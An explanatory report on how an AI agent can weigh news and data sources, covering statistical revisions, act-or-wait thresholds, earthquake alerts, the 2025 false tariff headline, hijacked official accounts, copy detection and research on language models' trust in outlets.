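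Economic growth figures change too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) calculates that between 2000 and 2024, its estimate of quarterly growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points in the two months after it was first released. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) lowered the growth rate from 1.4% to 0.7%. The bureau publishes early because the fullest data arrive only every five years, and a GDP figure published that late would be of little use.

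Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, show that whether large revisions are a good reason to discount first releases depends on how the errors arise. A first release could be a noisy measurement of the true value, or it could be an efficient forecast, which already makes the best use of everything known at the time and changes only when new information arrives.

Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points, revisions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the first release puts growth at 6%. If the release is a noisy measurement, the agent should move only part of the way from 2% to 6%. The Kalman gain is 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, so the agent's estimate should be about 4.8%. If the release is an efficient forecast, the estimate should be 6%, because the statisticians have already allowed for the noise in their data. The agent should still expect the final figure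 to differ from 6% by a couple of points.

Past revisions can distinguish the two cases:

- With noisy measurements, unusually high first releases tend to come down and unusually low ones tend to go up, so the first release predicts the revision. First releases also vary more than final figures, because they contain the extra noise.
- With efficient forecasts, nothing known at the time predicts the revision, including the first release itself. First releases vary less than final figures, because they don't yet reflect the later information.

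Mankiw and Shapiro applied this test to US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, from late 1975 to the end of 1982. The revisions were large. If the estimate published 15 days after the end of a quarter showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%. But earlier estimates, interest rates and stock returns didn't predict the overall revisions, and the growth figures became more variable with each revision. Both results are consistent with efficient forecasts, although they caution that the small sample limited the power of their tests.

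An agent should discount a raw measurement, such as a sensor reading or an eyewitness's post, for noise. But when a careful newsroom says a merger is "70% likely", it may already have allowed for the weakness of its sources. If the newsroom's 70% forecasts have come true about 70% of the time, the agent should use 70% without discounting it again.

Revisions to US job figures are partly predictable. Once a year, BLS corrects its survey estimates using tax records that cover nearly all employers, and Pinheiro and Quinlan find that past corrections help predict later ones. But a recent run of errors in one direction can be a poor guide to the next errors. In 2021, BLS raised its first monthly estimate in 11 months out of 12, and the year's revisions averaged +159,000 jobs a month. An agent that added 159,000 to each first estimate in 2022 would have overshot the third estimate by about 165,000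 a month, because the average revision that year was −6,000.

The annual corrections followed a similar pattern. BLS (2026) reported a correction of −861,000 jobs, or −0.5%, compared with an average size of 0.2% over the previous ten years. An economist quoted in Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) said many analysts then expected another large cut. The next preliminary correction was −79,000, which American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes as the smallest since 2021. When an agent estimates a source's bias from a few recent errors, it should therefore move that estimate toward the source's long-run average.

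### Acting, waiting or doing nothing

Suppose that acting on a report now gains 100 if it is true and loses 60 if it is false. Waiting for confirmation gains 70 if it is true, because some of the opportunity has gone, and nothing if it is false. If the report has probability p, the expected gains are

act now: 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

wait: 70p

Acting is better than doing nothing when p is above 37.5%, but it is better than waiting only when p is above about 67%. At 50%, acting is worth 20 and waiting is worth 35, so an agent that compares acting only with doing nothing will act, even though acting is worth 15 less than waiting.

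Waiting too long is as much of an error as acting too soon. An agent that waits at 95% gives up 25.5, slightly more than the 24 it would give up by acting at 40%. In experiments, language models have checked more than they needed to.

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected gain improves if it can get a piece of evidence before deciding. Evidence has no value if the agent would make the same choice whatever it showed. The option of waiting for confirmation adds the most, 26.25, when the report has a 37.5% chance of being true, because acting at once and doing nothing then have equal expected gain. It adds nothing above 67%. If checking also reduces the expected gain by 10, the agent should ignore the report below about 14%, check it between 14% and 56%, and act at once above 56%.

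Confirmation is worth less if the confirming source can be wrong. If that source confirms 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones, and acting on a false confirmation still loses 60, waiting is worth 66p − 3. The agent should then act immediately if p is above about 61%.

The threshold also falls as waiting becomes less profitable, for example when a trader's opportunity lasts ten minutes but confirmation takes two hours. When acting after confirmation would gain only 40, the agent should act now if the report is more than 50% likely to be true. When waiting would gain nothing, the threshold returns to 37.5%.

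Evidence often arrives piece by piece, and the agent has to decide after each piece whether to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The agent multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they arrive. It accepts the claim when the product reaches an upper limit, rejects it when the product reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps gathering evidence. If the agent is willing to accept a share α of false claims and reject a share β of true ones, the limits are approximately

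upper limit = (1 − β)/α

lower limit = β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. Suppose each report comes from a different source that is right 75% of the time, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 3 and a denial divides them by 3. The agent stops when the numbers of confirmations and denials differ by three. It needs 5.6 reports on average and makes the wrong choice 3.6% of the time. An agent that collected a fixed number of reports and followed the majority would need 11 to do as well.

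Wald's limits don't depend on the prior. A lead of three confirmations multiplies the odds by 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%, but a probability of 2% to only 36%. An agent that knows the prior should therefore set its limits on the posterior odds, based on how harmful errors and delays would be. The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent, so three outlets repeating one wire story don't count as three confirmations.

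### When waiting is dangerous

Earthquake warnings leave almost no time to check. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so waiting the two seconds that improved the Yibin estimate would leave people in a band about 7 kilometres wide without a warning. If a precaution is much less harmful than the damage it prevents, the agent should act even when damage is unlikely.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer who can stop the presses for $200 or risk $1,000 of damage. Stopping pays if the chance of damage is above 200/1,000, or 20%. For someone ducking under a desk, the threshold is far lower. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant costs more than $250 million, so the threshold there may be too high for alerts to be useful.

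They also simulated ten million California earthquakes, assuming an ideal system with immediate access to each quake's size and location. Even then, the shaking at a given place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of two. They considered a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as the precaution. Acting only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely reduced the user's losses by 28%. Acting at 5% reduced them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false. A well-chosen threshold can therefore produce a high share of false alarms.

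False alarms still cause disruption. On 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned a wide area of the country of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, then cancelled the warning eight minutes later. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the warning disrupted train services. The actual earthquake, in Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, had a magnitude of 6.9, and the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7. Stopping a train was still reasonable, because in a real megaquake the shaking would have happened during the eight minutes spent waiting for confirmation.

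Warning systems can add safeguards against false alerts, but these may delay real ones. In December 2025, the US ShakeAlert system issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. In its account of the error, the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) promises to filter out false signals better while keeping the requirement for extremely rapid alerts.

A partial or reversible action can be a good compromise. A security agent could block a server's outgoing traffic without disconnecting the server, and a trading agent could cancel its open orders without placing new ones. In the earlier example, suppose a partial action gains 80 if the report is true and loses 10 if it is false. It is the best choice when the probability that the report is true is between 50% and about 71%. Below that range waiting is better, and above it full action is better. Acting on half the stake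 now and waiting with the other half doesn't have this advantage if gains and losses both halve, because its value is the average of acting and waiting, which is never more than the better of the two.

Japan's warning system also lets users match their response to the strength of the evidence. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016), the agency issues some forecasts from a single station's data, and factories use them to control machinery quickly. A factory that loses little by pausing and restarting a machine can reasonably act on a signal too weak to justify evacuating a city.

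### What to do when a report is corrected

A correction should replace the report it corrects. When BLS cut its June 2025 job growth estimate from 147,000 to 14,000, the new estimate already included the survey responses behind the old one, so the old one added no information. Averaging the two would have given about 80,000, but the next estimate was −13,000.

The agent should then undo what it concluded from the original report. In the tariff example, one account's headline raised the probability from 2% to 38%. If the account withdraws the headline without saying why, the agent should remove the headline's contribution of 3.40 to the log-odds, which returns the probability to about 2%. A credible denial should lower it further. The agent should also remove the contribution of any outlet that only repeated the headline, but keep reports that had their own evidence. If it lowered another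 outlet's reliability rating for contradicting the headline, it should reverse that change too.

To respond to a later correction, the agent has to store which reports each conclusion and action depended on. If its memory holds only the note "tariff suspension likely," it can't tell whether the correction matters. With the sources attached, it can find the affected trades, reverse those it still can, and alert any person or agent that received the conclusion.

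The agent also has to find the correction. Zubiaga and colleagues found that tweets denying a rumour got the fewest retweets, whether the rumour was true or false and whether or not it had been settled. An agent that reads only popular posts may see the false report and miss the denial, so it should schedule times to check the source again.

Finally, the agent should update the source's record by comparing each version of the story with what actually happened and noting when that version was published. If an outlet posts a false story at noon and corrects it at 12:08, the agent should record an error at the first minute and an accurate report at eight minutes. Keeping only the final version would hide the outlet's early errors and spoil any later test that replays old news. Counting published corrections as errors would favour outlets that never correct anything.

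The cause of an error can show which future reports deserve less trust. In June 2026, four months before the magnitude 9.9 warning, the Japan Meteorological Agency's (JMA's) system mistook waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan, according to the agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026). That error gave an agent reason to trust the system's alerts somewhat less just after a large earthquake elsewhere, but no reason to distrust them all equally. JMA drew a similar distinction in 2016. After a faulty power unit at one station caused a false forecast, JMA kept 15 other stations with the same type of unit out of service until it had fixed its software.

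The agent should also account for repairs to a source. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that by 17 November the agency had fixed two defects behind the October warning. One let the system use different epicentres to calculate magnitude and shaking. The other, introduced by human error during an update, let distant earthquakes into the magnitude calculation. The agent should give the October error less weight when it estimates how the repaired system will perform, but keep it on record because a future update could introduce another defect.

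## When do agreement and a good record mislead?

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they reached the claim independently. On 7 April 2025, a false headline about US tariffs spread from an account with about 700 followers to Reuters in under ten minutes, mostly because each source repeated another.

### The tariff headline

Share prices had been falling since President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April. At about 8:30 a.m. in New York on 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide."

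Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reported that at 10:11 the X account Hammer Capital posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. At 10:13, the same words appeared on "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers. It mostly reposts headlines from Bloomberg's terminals but has no connection with the company. The account's owner had found nothing on the main news wires. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, the owner traced the headline to another trading account and judged it reliable because the market had already jumped 4.5%.

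At 10:15, an anchor on the business channel CNBC read the headline on air, and a colleague promised to find out where it came from. CNBC then showed it in an on-screen banner because an employee wrongly believed someone had confirmed it. At 10:19, Reuters sent an alert citing CNBC, according to WTTW's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

US shares gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones figures cited in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House press secretary had called the tariff-pause story "fake news". The gain was gone by 10:41. Reuters withdrew its story at 12:28.

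Walter Bloomberg later named Reuters as its source, and Hammer Capital named Reuters and CNBC. Both accounts had posted before either outlet ran anything.

### Scoring a false report that seems to come true

On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for most countries but not China. He told reporters the idea had been under consideration "over the last few days", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned a long talk with him on Sunday 6 April, as GBH (2025) reported. So Trump may well have been considering a pause when the headline appeared.

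There is also evidence against Bessent's claim that the tariff pause was a long-standing plan. Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues report that Trump had seemed fully behind the tariffs only a day earlier. The president's trade representative was defending them to Congress when the pause was announced, and seemed unaware of it. Bessent also had a motive to say the pause was planned, since he was denying that the market turmoil had caused it.

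An agent should score the headline's two claims separately. The claim that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause is false, but whether Trump was considering one is unresolved. Neither claim was that a pause would happen, so the announcement on 9 April doesn't make the headline right.

Even if Trump was considering a pause, Hammer Capital deserves little credit for the headline. It probably began as a misreading of Hassett's answer, which would have produced the same headline if Trump had no such plan, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. An agent that scores reports only by whether something similar happened later will reward accounts for posting plausible inventions.

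An agent should also score the White House's denial. The denial was right about Hassett, but an agent that took it as strong evidence against a pause that week would have been badly wrong.

### The arithmetic of dependent reports

Suppose a claim has a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and three sources report it. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,000, and the probability rises to about 91%. If two of the reports are automatic copies of the third, they would have followed it whether or not the claim was true, so they add no evidence. The odds are then 10 to 99, and the probability is about 9%.

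In general, the agent has to calculate each new report's ratio given the reports it already has:

ratio of report 2 = P(report 2 | claim true, report 1) / P(report 2 | claim false, report 1)

An outlet that copies automatically repeats every headline it sees, true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. If an outlet checks first, and repeats 90% of the true headlines it sees and 20% of the false ones, its ratio is 4.5, so its agreement is some evidence that the headline is true.

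Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. If three reporters accurately quote the same official, their reports together are no stronger evidence than the official's own statement.

The agent usually isn't sure whether sources are independent, and even a small chance of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each of three sources reports 50% of true claims and 5% of false ones, but there is a 10% chance that two of them repeat whatever the third posts. All three will then report about 16% of true claims and 0.5% of false ones. This combined ratio of about 32 raises a claim with a prior of 1% to only 24%. Three independent sources would all report a given false claim only once in 8,000 times, so when all three do report one, copying is nearly always the reason.

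An agent that treats all agreement as copying will make an equally large error in the opposite direction, giving a probability of 9% to a claim that should get 91%.

A price movement can also be a dependent report. Walter Bloomberg's owner took the market's jump as confirmation, but the buyers may have been reading the same headline. Hammer Capital said trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09, two minutes before Hammer Capital posted it. A jump in prices supports a headline only to the extent that some buyers have other information about the event.

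### How to detect copying

The best clue to copying is a shared mistake. Two good sources will often agree on the right answer, but they have many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turn this into a calculation. Let ε be the chance that a source's own answer is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each question that two sources both answer then multiplies the odds that one copies the other by

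- 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) if they give the same right answer
- 1 − c + cn/ε if they give the same wrong answer
- 1 − c if they give different answers

With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, about 400 and 0.2. If the estimated chance of copying starts at 20%, five shared right answers raise it only to 38%, while one shared wrong answer on its own raises it to 99%.

Identifying copiers and finding the right answers depend on each other, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two, as Dawid and Skene's does. It gives a copier's answers less weight rather than discarding them, because copiers sometimes do their own work. With c = 0.8, a source that copies from one other source gets a fifth of a vote.

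Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books:

| Method | Correct author lists | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% | 0.2 seconds |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% | 1.1 seconds |
| Allowing for copying only | 83% | 28 seconds |
| Both | 87% | 186 seconds |

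In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple vote, because the copiers' agreement made them look accurate. Being widely copied wasn't a sign of accuracy among the bookstores either, since a vote among only the ten or so most-copied bookstores got 58% of the author lists right.

This method needs some changes for breaking news. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so with the same settings, a shared error multiplies the odds that one source copied another by about 4 instead of 400. Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying. Two reporters might independently misunderstand Hassett, but they are unlikely to independently choose the same words in capital letters.

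Timing helps show who copied whom, and *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, a companion paper by Dong and colleagues, uses changes in sources' data over time to infer copying. But timing is weak evidence by itself, because two reporters at one press conference can publish within a minute of each other without copying. Citations are the easiest clue to use when they are accurate. Reuters named CNBC, so an agent could identify its alert as a copy without statistics. An agent should also check that the cited report came first, which would have shown that both accounts' claims to have relied on Reuters were false.

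Copy detection can make finding the truth 10 to 100 times slower, according to Li, Dong and colleagues in *Scaling up Copy Detection*. An agent can do most of this work in advance by learning from old stories which outlets tend to repeat which others. It can then look up these patterns when news breaks.

### When a good record no longer applies

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers using the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said President Obama was injured. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reports that the tweet went to nearly 2 million followers and wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in three minutes. AP announced the hack at 1:12, according to The Washington Times (2013), and share prices recovered. The Department of Justice later charged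 members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, over a conspiracy that included the tweet.

AP's journalists had earned its good record, but they hadn't written the tweet. An agent should therefore estimate separately how accurate a newsroom is and how likely it is that someone else controls its account.

The risk of hijacking limits how strong the evidence from any post can be. If hackers would post a particular false story with probability h, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/h, however careful the journalists are. Suppose the prior for an attack on the White House is 1 in 100,000 on any given day, AP would certainly report a real attack, and its journalists would report one by mistake on 1 day in 10 million. AP's post would make an attack 99% likely if hijacking were impossible, but only about 50% likely if hackers post such a story on 1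 day in 100,000.

Silence from other sources can quickly make a report much less credible. If two other news agencies would each have an 80% chance of reporting a real explosion within five minutes, and would do so independently, silence from both lowers the 50% to about 4%. An agent should also raise its estimate of h when it learns of an attempted break-in. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that before the false tweet, attackers had sent deceptive messages to AP's network to steal access, although an outside agent might not have known this in time.

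Official accounts have the same weakness. In January 2024, hackers used the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to announce that the agency had approved funds holding bitcoin. CoinDesk's *Alabama Man Sentenced for Hacking SEC’s Social Media* (2025) says the price of bitcoin rose by $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 once the hack came to light. The SEC did approve the funds the next day (McGrath, 2024). The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Arrested for Role in Securities and Exchange Commission X Account* calls the announcement false and premature. An agent should score it as false, because it claimed that the approval had already happened. The announcement is not evidence about the accuracy of the SEC's own staff.

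A forger can use a trusted source's name without hacking the source. Jones (2025) reports in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* that Twitter's shares once rose by more than 8% after a fake story in the style of Bloomberg News described a $31 billion takeover offer. In November 2026, people shared an image of a supposed Trump post cancelling a cryptocurrency bill. Lead Stories checked Trump's account and found no such post (*Trump Did NOT Post On Truth Social The 'CLARITY Act' Is Canceled*, 2026).

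### Sources that exploit a reputation or discard one

A source can also build trust on small matters in order to exploit it on a large one. Suppose an account correctly answers 200 easy yes-or-no questions about company results. With a uniform prior on its accuracy, the estimate is 201/202, which gives a likelihood ratio of 201. If the account then announces a merger that had a 1% prior probability, the probability rises to 67%. But those 200 answers are weak evidence of what the owner will do when a lie is worth a million dollars. If one such account in 50 exists to plant a lie like this, the likelihood ratio is at most 50 and the probability is at most 34%.

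Dong and colleagues simulated a version of this attack against 25 honest sources, 20 of them copiers. Four attackers were enough to make the system accept one false value, if they were accurate on nearly everything else and mixed in some random answers to disguise their copying. The defence was much stronger against an attempt to falsify five values, which took more than 700 attackers because each extra shared error made the copying easier to detect.

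After the lie, the owner can open a new account. If the agent gives new accounts the average record of their class, anyone with a worse record gains by starting again, which lowers the newcomers' average. For example, if 300 of 1,000 new accounts belong to returning owners who are right 20% of the time, and the other 700 are right 70% of the time, the class average is 55%. The agent will trust the honest newcomers too little and the returning owners too much until their records diverge.

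Making new identities expensive would help, but X's blue badge now shows only that the owner pays for a subscription, usually $8 a month according to a user quoted in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025). The agent can also use copy detection. If a new account repeats the old one's unusual errors and phrases, the agent can carry over some of the old record, but it shouldn't carry over all of it, since an innocent fan may repeat the same errors.

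Giving newcomers no weight would remove the reward for changing names, but it would also exclude eyewitnesses. The first person to photograph a refinery fire may never have posted news before. However, an agent searching a whole platform will find somebody claiming almost anything. Suppose that in any hour, each of a million accounts has a 1-in-10-million chance of falsely reporting this fire. The agent will find at least one false report about 10% of the time. Even if a real fire would always produce a post, the agent is only about 10 times as likely to find one when there is a fire as when there isn't. The same post would be far stronger evidence if it came from a local resident whom the agent had chosen to follow beforehand.

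Photographs of a fire taken by two people from different angles would be much stronger evidence than a thousand reposts of one photograph. The agent should look for separate witnesses instead of waiting for a well-known outlet to report the fire, since the outlet may be relying on the same original post.

### What the safeguards cost

Authenticating the channel means checking that a post appears on the account it claims to come from, and that the account belongs to the named person or organisation. This takes seconds and rarely makes the agent reject a true report. It would have exposed the forged Trump post and shown that the Walter Bloomberg account didn't belong to Bloomberg, but it would not have caught the false AP or SEC posts, because intruders published those from the real accounts. For such posts, the agent needs a second channel that the same intruder is unlikely to control, such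 as the organisation's website or a phone call to its press office.

Tracing a report's origin takes longer. Kate Starbird, a disinformation researcher quoted by Michigan Public, says verification is slow partly because the original source is often hard to find. Nobody has established who first wrote the tariff headline. But the headline named Hassett, and his Fox interview had been public for more than an hour and a half, so an agent could have compared the two before the White House responded. Even a partial trace would have helped. ForexLive, a market news site, warned at 10:14 that the headline's source was unclear, which alone would have given an agent reason to count all the repetitions as one report. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, argue that provenance can distinguish a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a real one, but content alone can't.

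Requiring independent corroboration sacrifices more than any other safeguard. In the earlier example, acting at once gained 100 on a true report and lost 60 on a false one, while waiting reduced the gain to 70. Suppose a second independent report arrives in time for 75% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and the agent acts only if it gets one. This is better than acting at once when the first report is less than about 55% likely to be true. At 40%, the requirement raises the average gain by 15 per report. At 80%, it lowers the average gain by 27 per report, and the agent never acts on a quarter of the true ones. Whether to require corroboration should therefore depend on how likely the claim is to be true.

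Who does the corroborating also matters. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics whom Czopek interviewed, says newsrooms should have got a response from the White House before publishing the tariff story. That would have prevented the error about Hassett. But an agent that accepted only official confirmation would miss true reports about plans that officials want to hide or haven't heard of. On 9 April, even the trade representative seemed not to know about the pause.

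Capping a source's influence means limiting the likelihood ratio that the agent gives to its reports. With a cap of 20, one source can raise a claim's probability from 1% to at most 17%, but two independent sources can raise it to 80%. The cap makes the agent slow to act on scoops from the best sources, since a source with a true ratio of 200 should raise the probability to 67% alone. A risk h of hijacking or planted lies already limits the ratio to 1/h, which gives a principled way to set the cap. The cap must also cover all the accounts that one person controls, or that person can get around it by opening more.

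A lower cap than that makes the agent's beliefs less accurate. The agent can instead believe the source as much as the evidence warrants and limit how much money it bets on that source's reports. A trading agent might think a merger 67% likely but buy only a small position until a second source reports it. This gives up some profit when the report is true, but it reduces what a liar can gain by spending months earning the agent's trust.

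## Do language models trust the more reliable outlets?

When an agent has neither a checked record nor a published rating for an outlet, its language model may still have learned the outlet's reputation in training. These reputations are roughly right. In the final, February 2025 version of their audit, Yang and Menczer asked nine models from 2024 to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites, given each site's web address. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts, down from 0.59 in the 2024 version.

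The models knew less about obscure sites, but the ratings they did give these sites were not clearly less accurate than their ratings of popular ones. Larger models more often declined to rate sites they knew too little about, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 judge outlets by their homepages. These models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on over 90% of the outlets it rated high or low, but GPT-4o mini classed 75% of the medium-rated outlets as unreliable.

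A model that can rate an outlet when asked may still not use that knowledge when the outlet reports something.

### How far does an outlet's report move a model's answer?

Learn2Discern, the benchmark that Ashkinaze and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether language models trust the more reliable outlets. Its 4,248 questions have numerical answers. Some come from trivia sets and real web searches, and others from public statistics that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

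The model first answered the question unaided. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given a different figure, and asked, "What do you think now?" The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers used the combined expert score described earlier to choose 132 sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. They varied the site independently of the figure, so reliable sites were no more accurate in the test than unreliable ones. Any difference in how the model responded to the two groups must therefore come from the sites' names.

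The benchmark measures source discernment as the rank correlation between how much a model changes its answer after reading a site's figure and the site's reliability score. If the model answers 50 before reading the figure and 53 after, the change is 3. A correlation of 0 means the site's reliability makes no difference to how much the model changes its answer.

Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Overall, the correlation was 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. But a correlation of 0.07 is so low that the models hardly follow popularity either.

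The correlation is a harsh measure because it pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size. A model that moves a tenth of the way on a question about millions of people records a larger change than one that moves all the way on a question about a spider's legs. Even a model that weighted every site perfectly would therefore score well below 1. The benchmark also has a fairer measure, which compares pairs of trials with the same question and the same alteration. The model moved further for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of pairs, where chance is 50% and a tie counts as half. Ties can't explain such a low figure, because a model that tied on half of the pairs and got the rest right would score 75%.

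Larger and newer models were no better overall. GPT-4o scored 0.06, twice as high as its smaller version, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini both scored 0.03. Newer models were better at judging the claim itself. The correlation between how far a model moved its answer and how much closer the claimed figure would bring that answer to the truth rose from 0.08 for GPT-4o to 0.22 for GPT-5. This skill depends on the information a model already has. Models revised their answers best on the sets of questions where their first answers were most accurate, and they have the least information about events that are a few minutes old.

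GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so later ones may do better. The researchers also wrote each claim into the prompt instead of having the model retrieve it, and a model might reasonably give little weight to a user's report of what any site said. To test this, they told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had found or verified the site's figure. Source discernment didn't change significantly, but the models still weren't reading a real page.

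### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model could fail this test because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these explanations with a prompt that asks the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The prompt also tells the model to change its answer a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

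The models' ratings of the sites correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models could tell moderately well which sites were reliable. A model's own rating correlated at 0.46 with how far the model then moved, so models applied their ratings only loosely, even though they had just written them down and been told to use them. The prompt raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089, which is still very low.

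If the ratings reflected only the site, and affected the answer in the same way whether or not they were correct, source discernment should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but it was lower. One possible reason is that the models had already read the claim when they rated the site. An implausible figure in the claim may have lowered both the rating and the change in the answer, which would raise the 0.46 without making the model any better at telling good sites from bad. An agent could avoid this by rating the source before it sees the claim.

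Another prompt, which described the task as Bayesian updating, also improved source discernment, but it made models update too far and abandon more correct answers. Asking models to decide first whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, which they had abandoned in 8% of all trials.

### Strong preferences when sources compete

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of two news stories had the higher journalistic standards. The stories in each pair had the same meaning but different outlets' names attached. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly favoured the same outlets.

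The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The models chose one of three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the models' apparent political preference for certain content is therefore a preference for certain outlets.

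Favouring an outlet can be reasonable, since its name can indicate its journalistic standards. Some of the models' preferences also varied sensibly by subject. When choosing reading for a seminar, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons between health papers, but in only 19% of those between computer vision papers.

Other preferences are harder to defend. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured sources with fewer. Models also responded differently to a source's age depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. If a model judges a source mainly by how its name looks, it may trust an impostor with a convincing name more than the real organisation's own account.

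A model's preference for a source can also outweigh the quality of what the source offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues had 12 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They first compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results, to see which sites each model favoured. Most models favoured Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

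The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that chose just one of them typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the worse item came from the avoided site and the better one from the favoured site, and was 19% when the model had no clear preference between the sites. Some of this could be reasonable, since a site may have advantages that the request didn't mention, such as easier refunds. But the name also has an effect of its own. When the researchers swapped the sites' names between two products, the same product did better under the favoured name with every model, by 19 to 65 percentage points.

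Models seem to use a source's name partly to fill in missing information. In an experiment on five models, many requests specified a price, but the product descriptions didn't give one. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions reduced the favoured shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share fell only from 96% to 94%.

Ordinary training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met a request. Each product carried the name of one of two invented shops. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When its name was on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. The models had in effect learned the shop's track record,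 which would be useful if the descriptions were incomplete, but they kept relying on it even when the descriptions showed that the products were equally good.

### Repeating a claim can outweigh its source

The earlier tests used real names, which carry associations with politics and fame as well as reliability. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or product. Each table came from a government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability the model gave each answer.

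All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The ranking by source type is plausible for routine facts such as someone's date of birth, but it would be a poor one for a government's account of its own misconduct.

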